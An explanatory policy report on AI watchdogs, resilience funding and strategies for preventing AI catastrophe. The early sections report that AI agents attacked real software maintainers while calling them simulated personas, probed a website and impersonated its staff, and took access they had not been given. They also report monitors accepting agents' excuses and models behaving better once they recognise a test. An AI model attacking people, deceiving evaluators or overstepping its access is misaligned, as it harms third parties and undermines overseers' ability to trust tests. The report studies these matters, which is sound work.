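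Most testing resumed around 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident. That is a large part of a buffer of a few months, so an accident at a watchdog can reduce early warning even if it harms nobody. AISI avoided a complete gap by testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model made these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

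Other outside testers have had similar accidents. In Anthropic's four incidents, a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline models to the internet during tests that were all built by one evaluation partner. In October, agents in an outside alignment test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents reached no private data. More watchdogs will mean more tests of this kind, so evaluators need containment as good as they would demand of a developer.

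### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake.

When an agent's record gets too long for the model, software replaces it with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator generating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate sessions, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful.

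After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a "DO NOT ATTACK" section added as well, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would hurt real people.

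Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They can't confirm this without knowing more about how Anthropic trained the model, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

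A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's excuses. Anthropic had its own incident with Mythos 5 and found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the problem was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because its main reason for holding back was that the attack would be impractical.

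### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models' low rates may not mean they are safer. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

The error could be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but attacks in 10% of the runs it does not recognise as tests. Testers would see attacks in 1% of runs, a tenth of the rate in real use. Tests can also overstate the rate of attacks. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

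Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 claimed that real people were part of a simulation. The advice doesn't help with judging good behaviour, because watchdogs need records of work outside tests for that. Embedded staff may be able to get these records, which is probably the best argument for embedding them. More realistic tests would help too, but the most realistic option is to connect agents to the real internet, which AISI now has good reason to avoid.

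### Dependence and redactions

A watchdog that needs a company's permission has a reason not to upset it, as METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face investigation. Money can create the same pressure. METR limits this by relying mainly on donations, although it still uses free access to the companies' models. Having several watchdogs helps, because a company that excludes one for being critical will have to explain why to the others. A legal right of access would help more, but of the five watchdogs in the table, only the AI Office has one.

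Redactions are less of a problem if the watchdog has read the redacted text. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its report on the four companies, METR gave the same assurance about redactions as in its later Hugging Face report. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than trusting the company whose conduct is in question.

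### Too few people

METR has staff at Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, investigated the Hugging Face attack and agreed to review AISI's accident. These roles reflect its strong reputation, but they also mean that a blind spot at METR could affect all of this work.

There is far more material than people can read. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Reading those at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Watchdogs will also have to use AI, as METR did at OpenAI. Using models from different developers would reduce the risk that a reviewing model rates the behaviour of similar models too leniently.

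### Findings that nobody has to act on

AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra was the kind of early warning that watchdogs are supposed to provide, but AISI had no power to delay the release. The embedded assessors and CAISI have no such power either. Publishing findings still has some effect. METR updated its review of Anthropic's risk report because it expected the company to revise the public version, and other organisations can use published findings to improve their own defences. A company under commercial pressure may still prefer a bad report to a delay. Among these watchdogs, only the European Commission can issue a binding order based on its findings, and on 4 December it had not yet opened its planned investigation of either company.

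## Who pays for resilience

Most watchdogs rely on donations or taxes, because the people they protect have little reason to buy their services individually. Many other defences against AI harms are hard to fund for the same reason. Economists call these *public goods* because it is hard to stop people who don't pay from benefiting, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same open-source software library, and finding and fixing its flaws would cost $1 million (all numbers are invented). Each company would avoid $5,000 in losses on average, so together they would gain $5 million. But a company that paid for all the work itself would lose $995,000, while one that waited for somebody else to pay would get the benefit free. If they all wait, the flaws stay. A company big enough to save $2 million would pay for the work by itself, so markets do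 fund some public goods, but too little.

Clean air and disease monitoring also benefit people who don't pay for them. A school that buys an air filter may save no money, while parents miss fewer days of work because their children are sick less often. A city that finds a new virus by sequencing its sewage warns every other city, including those in countries that didn't help pay for the sequencing.

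The shortfall may be very large. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones estimates that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, and more than 20% in some scenarios. The estimate is high because people value their lives highly. $310 billion is about $900 per American. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, spending that much is justified only if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least about one in 11,000. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing AI risk, including research on safer models, and nobody knows what resilience programmes could achieve with a budget of that size. Jones doesn't claim to know the right number, only that it is far above current spending.

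### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has promised to cover some of the shortfall. A restructuring in October 2025 left it with shares then worth about $130 billion, according to its chair (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). It pledged a combined $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) added a target of at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum also covers jobs and community programmes, and part of it counts towards the $25 billion.

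Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In June, Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, described four areas of work:

- Biosecurity grants will favour defences that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- Cybersecurity grants will concentrate on organisations that can't afford good defences, since large companies can pay for their own.
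- Model safety grants will support independent evaluators, ways to check models in use, and alignment research.
- Grants on AI and young people will start with independent research on how the technology affects their development.

The first three follow the public-goods argument fairly closely. The Foundation's list omitted cybersecurity in March, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but included it by June.

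Zaremba also wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. That is about 13% of the $1 billion planned for the year. The Foundation has not said how it will divide the $25 billion between health and resilience. If resilience received the same share, it would get a little over $3 billion.

### Pledges and payments

The Foundation has since named many recipients of other grants. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, arguing that no single institution has enough reason or capacity to pay for some of the most valuable ones. ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports a $40 million award for work on cancer vaccines. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed 163 local non-profits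 that would share $50 million.

Resilience grants are much harder to trace. None of the ten latest announcements on the OpenAI Foundation's news page that autumn was about them, and in October the resilience entry on the foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's June essay. A foundation recruitment notice mentions support for detecting new biological threats but gives no recipient or amount.

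| Commitment | Amount | What had happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation: health and resilience | $25 billion | Pledged without a timetable |
| Foundation: all programmes, for a year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved by December, with several hundred million dollars paid out |
| Foundation: first resilience grants | More than $130 million | Close to final in June; no list of recipients on its news page by October |
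| OpenAI, the company: cyber defence | $1 billion | Pledged in September as subsidised access, training and support |

The December figures come from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short Chinese report on the Foundation's tax filing. The charity's giving rose from $2.6 million in 2023 to about $7.6 million in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax form for that year, and to about $41 million in 2025.

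It is still giving away very little of what it owns. By the end of 2025 its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so that year's grants came to about a fortieth of 1%. US law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. But the rule doesn't apply, because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

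The OpenAI Foundation also faces a practical obstacle, because its endowment is a single stake that is hard to sell, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June to list its shares, which should eventually make selling easier. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend $25 billion, even if all of the money went to health and resilience, but people need the defences within an adaptation buffer of a few months.

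The company's own $1 billion is separate from the Foundation's $1 billion. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers essential services subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training and technical help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the pledge to the criticism that followed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI gives a water utility access that normally sells for $100,000 but costs $40,000 to supply, the gift can be valued at either amount. The utility may also become a paying customer later. Still, a utility with no security staff may need the training more than cash.

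### Public money

Governments can pay for public goods without waiting for donors, because they can make everyone contribute. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies will add up to £200 million, but in credits and access to models. Credits can pay for designing a diagnostic test but not for the technicians who try it out, so the laboratory's cash budget is much closer to £100 million than to £300 million.

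In the United States, cuts to public health have been far larger than any private gift for resilience. The $11.4 billion cut to state and local health departments in 2025 is about 88 times the Foundation's first round of resilience grants. Even if courts restored nine-tenths of that money, the remaining cut would exceed the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to give to all causes in a year. The $50 million for CEPI replaces only a tenth of the cancelled vaccine work. NIST's new duties on DNA screening have no guaranteed budget.

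Governments also pay for a lot of resilience through spending that isn't labelled as such, including on hospitals and police, so these sums don't add up to a national total. They do show that a change in one public health budget can easily exceed the spending of a large philanthropic programme.

A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, much of it for computing. The first resilience grants would not have paid for even one. This comparison doesn't show how much money resilience needs, since respirators and wastewater tests are cheap by the standards of AI, but it makes it hard to argue that the industry can't afford to contribute more.

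### When a developer's charity pays

The Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in what people think of OpenAI's models. This hardly matters for some grants, such as those for air filters, which remove the same share of virus particles whoever pays for them. It matters more when the Foundation funds an evaluator of OpenAI's models, because the evaluator's budget for next year may depend on the Foundation. The interest could also affect which projects get funded, since stockpiling respirators does OpenAI no harm, while a study might conclude that OpenAI should delay its next model.

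The two organisations also share most of their leaders. According to Inside Philanthropy, all but one of the Foundation's directors had a vote on the company's board in June, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a coalition of more than 60 organisations that formed to make sure the charity's assets benefit the public.

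In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with experience at CAISI, to its board. He will also attend the company's board meetings, without a vote. His appointment slightly weakens the overlap, but a commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* complained that AI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety and that the appointment would discourage honest criticism of them.

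The Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently. Taylor defends the shared leadership as a way to keep the company focused on its mission. The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, and its safety committee can require changes or delays before OpenAI releases a model. The claim of independence is in tension with Taylor's defence, because closer ties to the company help the Foundation steer it but make the Foundation less independent.

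Zaremba's case for the grants themselves is stronger. Companies already spend heavily on the safety of their own models, but society also needs independent institutions, which need funding. Money from an interested party is usually better than no money if the terms protect the recipient. An evaluator with five years of guaranteed funding can publish an unwelcome finding in the second year without much risk. The Foundation could also publish every grant and let an outside panel choose the evaluators. It already gives local non-profits some protection, since their grants are unrestricted and they can use any company's AI tools, or none.

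Other funders can reduce the conflict of interest, though many are smaller or also have ties to AI. The Hewlett Foundation is funding research on whether AI models' test scores predict what people can do in a biology laboratory, a question that Hong and colleagues' trial left open for newer models. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* puts the grant at $3.4 million, about a fortieth of the OpenAI Foundation's first resilience round.

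Redwood Research, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) worries in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their market value. A crash in AI shares could then shrink the watchdogs' budgets without making the models already in circulation any less capable.

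### Levies and liability

Under a levy, companies would no longer choose how much to contribute. A 1% levy on a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would raise $300 million a year, more than twice the Foundation's first resilience round. A public body could use the money to fund evaluators even if the developer disliked their findings. However, a levy on revenue would miss a developer that releases a dangerous open-weight model for free, and one country can't easily tax developers in another. A legislature could also later divert the money to other uses.

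Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for the harm they cause. It works best when the damage is moderate and the cause is clear, as it was at Hugging Face. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion. The developer would refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though that is much less than the expected damage.

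Compulsory liability insurance would reduce this problem, up to the amount of cover the law required. It could also improve the checks on developers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues that auditors chosen by the developer have a conflict of interest, whereas insurers would be risking their own money on their assessments. That is a serious objection to the White House deal, under which companies pick their auditors. But insurers have almost no past losses from AI catastrophes on which to base their premiums.

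### Asking insurers to cost a catastrophe

American insurers faced the same lack of data on terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover, with the government paying most of the losses above a threshold. If total insured losses stay below a limit set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later premiums.

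Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying one part of this programme for AI, the annual "data call". It works as follows:

1. The Treasury's insurance office writes a detailed scenario. In 2026, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software.
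2. Insurers estimate what the scenario would cost them and the government. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with very little relevant business.
3. An outside organisation combines the answers, removes the insurers' names and passes the results to the Treasury.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind a proposed programme to develop AI scenarios and estimate the losses they would cause. The proposal is partly a response to people's habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion. Military-style exercises about AI already exist, but Carpenter and colleagues note that these don't produce systematic estimates of losses. The researchers also expect the programme's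 scenarios to prompt countermeasures even if the estimates are poor.

AI catastrophes could be larger than terrorist attacks, spread across the world and set off further disasters. Cyber insurance is still immature after two decades, and one reader of the essay replied that insurers had already refused to cover AI risk because they can't quantify it. Carpenter and colleagues answer that an epidemic or a cyberattack does much the same kinds of damage whether or not AI helped cause it, so insurers can draw on existing estimates. They add that terrorism looked uninsurable in 2001 but now has a thriving insurance market. These are good reasons to try the exercise, though a government guarantee supported the terrorism market as it grew.

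A data call would collect estimates of what a scenario would cost if it happened, but pricing AI risk also requires estimates of how likely the scenario is. A $240 billion loss with a 0.3% annual chance implies a premium of at least $720 million a year, but with a 0.01% chance the minimum is $24 million. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. It is hard to see how this would happen unless insurers also had to estimate probabilities, and forecasters' estimates of the probability of an engineered epidemic differ by a factor of 200 or more.

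Insurers' estimates can also leave out most of the damage. Insurance was expected to cover no more than a fifth of large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and no policy fully makes up for a death. Public agencies could add deaths and uninsured losses to each scenario, which would make the results much more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

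## Resilience, restricted access or slower development

A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe can make society more resilient, keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it, or slow the development of AI for everyone. Supporters of each strategy usually accept some of the others, but they disagree about which to rely on most.

### Keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors

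Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would treat advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Their nonproliferation plan, aimed at terrorists and small rogue states, has three parts:

- **Chips.** Sellers need a licence that records each chip, its buyer and any later transfer, and inspectors check that the chips are where the records place them. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone has smuggled it abroad.
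- **Weights.** Companies protect their models against well-funded terrorist groups and against insiders who would leak them on principle. Countries agree not to release the weights of any model with the ability of an expert virologist.
- **Safeguards.** Models refuse dangerous requests, but researchers who prove who they are and what they need get fuller access. Developers are presumed partly liable if someone uses their model to cause great harm.

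The case for starting with chips is that they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and computing power largely determines what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its test scores. But running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls achieve little once someone has released the model's weights.

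The plan doesn't try to keep AI from other great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security good enough to stop the best state spies would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers American companies need. They rely instead on deterrence, with each side able to sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. The plan therefore works only if China also keeps dangerous models from terrorists. They expect China to do this out of self-interest, much as the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse.

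So far, Chinese companies have released the strongest open-weight models, although Moonshot's removal of material about cyberattacks suggests some shared concern. The red line on virology may also have come too late. OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on a written test in April 2025, and open-weight models trail by 3 to 12 months, so some of them have probably reached that level by now.

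### Resilience as the main policy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a single line of defence. Like Toner, they expect restrictions to need harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies making models, and a flaw in one model could then affect every service built on it.

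Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards inside a model can ever be the main protection against misuse, because the model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or phishing. The identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would supply some of that information, but only for models that run on the developer's servers.

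Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on defences close to where the harm would happen, such as email filters and DNA screening. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early-warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and competition between regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue these measures cautiously.

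In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but it later reversed most of these policies, and encryption now protects online banking.

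They are open to some restrictions. They consider voluntary commitments to test models before release fairly mild, and accept that these could give defenders more time.

The weakest part of their case, which they acknowledge, is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at providing these. Restricting a few companies is much easier. The unfinished bills on DNA screening and the cuts to public health suggest that they are right about the difficulty, and their strategy depends on overcoming it.

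### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make protecting easier than attacking, and should prefer those that don't need a central authority to run them. Examples include technologies for clean indoor air and secure software. Buterin calls this approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and *acc* for acceleration. Buterin also expects a world that is easy to defend to be freer, because people need less protection from a powerful state.

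In July 2025 Buterin applied this idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that a world with AI that could design such weapons should also have much better medicine, air cleaning and detection of outbreaks. He makes similar arguments about hacking and about AI that manipulates people.

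This is a good objection to the scenario's technology, but it applies less to how quickly people would put the defences in place. AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but fitting it in every school would still take years. Even with software, maintainers have patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported.

In *d/acc: one year later*, from January 2025, Buterin first proposes liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could stop either all the chips or none, so no country could exempt itself.

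### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Every version of resilience rests on the assumption that people can mount an adequate defence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned this assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known beforehand that it would be much harder than that.

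Defence might fail even if it stops nearly every attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city. In a world of eight billion, that would be 800 people. If each tried once and defenders stopped 99% of the attempts, eight cities would still be lost. Defenders would have to stop about 99.99% to bring the expected number of lost cities well below one.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop a small group from preparing an attack, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people will always want to cause destruction. He considers worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance as remedies, but recognises that a tyrant could abuse both. He argues that nobody should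 be confident the hypothesis is false, without claiming that it is true.

Supporters of resilience reply that the dangers AI has increased so far mostly involve known kinds of harm. They add that an attack with a pathogen still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders can intervene at each point. Permanent worldwide surveillance could itself become a catastrophe if the wrong people controlled it, which is a large part of why Buterin prefers decentralised defences. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

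These are strong reasons not to build a surveillance state against a danger that may never exist, but they don't show that every future technology will have an affordable defence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out, for example, that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on a shield against nuclear missiles and never got one that worked. Countries have so far avoided nuclear war without total surveillance, partly through deterrence and control of uranium. Restricting a key material can therefore sometimes be a middle course, though it would not work if the material were as common as glass.

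### Amodei's plan to pace development

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues for slowing AI progress without stopping it, and gives two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents can do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

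Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for saving a slowdown for the sweet spot.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next ones. Amodei still opposes a full pause, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits.

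In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the idea of regulation but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, since Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This objection is stronger against voluntary pacing than against Amodei's proposed law, under which a public agency would make the decisions.

### How much time the delays would buy

Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed a large training run by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this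 effect.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
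| | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Withholding Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 months | A comparable open-weight model |
| Buterin's cut in computing | 1–2 years (intended) | Further AI progress |

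The waits apply to each new model, so together they delay superintelligence by more than the length of one wait. The total delay is still less than the sum of the waits, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations of Claude are needed to reach superintelligence. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, that would add only 84 days.

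These waits are all much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

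### Time that only defence can use

The delays in the table guard against different dangers. A developer following Amodei's waiting period could still sell the new model, so the wait would do more to prevent a runaway loop of AI research than to prevent misuse. Glasswing, by contrast, kept a model from the public without requiring slower research.

A slowdown by frontier companies alone can shorten the warning that defenders get. In the earlier hypothetical example, frontier models became dangerous in month 12 and open-weight models in month 16. If only the frontier companies slow down, by two months, their models become dangerous in month 14. Open-weight models may still become dangerous in month 16, which would cut Toner's adaptation buffer from four months to two. The slowdown would help more if open-weight developers learn from the frontier models' output, because they would slow down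 too.

Restrictions that last a few months help against misuse only if someone improves the defences in the meantime. In 126 days, a software maintainer could fix several serious flaws, but a water utility could hardly replace its old control systems. Defenders also depend on the restrictions, because without them an attacker may get a new model on the same day they do.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Safeguards on commercial models, for example, held up Hugging Face's investigation. Giving verified defenders fuller access would solve much of this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support it, as could Hendrycks and colleagues.

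### Where the disagreements lie

The two camps disagree less about the spread of AI capabilities than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly right that building a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor that its abilities don't stay exclusive for long. The lag of 3 to 12 months supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions can't be the main defence, though a short restriction can still be useful.

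Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology, where cures are slow to develop, and in critical infrastructure, where old software goes unpatched for years, but not in frequently updated software such as Chrome. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders gained from them because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. But they concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. The evidence fits this division between frequently and rarely updated systems fairly well, since GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although it succeeded against Firefox, which also updates often.

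The deepest disagreement is about AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect companies to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think people will probably lose control if they let AI research run itself at full speed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, considers a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

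The Hugging Face attack is evidence against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Nobody had trusted the agents with access to another company's computers, but they took it during a test. Hugging Face's defences eventually cut them off, though, which supports the claim that protection outside the model helps against misaligned AI as well as criminals.

How much state power people will accept depends on the answer to this question. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's three objections is that restricting a developer because a criminal misuses its model burdens someone who isn't directly responsible. That objection largely disappears when a developer loses control of its own agents, because the developer is then responsible. Amodei's plan would also go through a legislature, which answers a second objection. The third still applies, because the plan would restrict companies before a catastrophe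 had happened, as nearly any attempt to prevent one must.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting hacking tools as long as AI helps defenders more than attackers, so a lasting rise in successful attacks on well-defended targets would be evidence against their position. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Forecasts of catastrophe would probably not persuade them, because forecasters have no similar past events to learn from and give estimates that vary by orders of magnitude.

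AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overturn any argument about what it can't do. If AI takes over most AI research and progress hardly speeds up, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the most important step. Progress has sped up since the summer, which favours its view so far, but a few months of acceleration fall far short of superintelligence.

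Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a technology that favours defenders should spread widely. If hospitals and power companies could fix flaws as fast as attackers found them, much of the case for restricting AI's hacking abilities would disappear, but the case for restricting its virology abilities would remain. The strongest evidence against Buterin's argument would be one developer pulling so far ahead that nobody else had adequate defensive tools.

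Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely, but the essays don't name a finding that would show this. Lifland is more specific about when to give up on a pause. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Bostrom's hypothesis is the hardest to test. Another century without a black ball would be only weak evidence against it, since the next invention could still be one.
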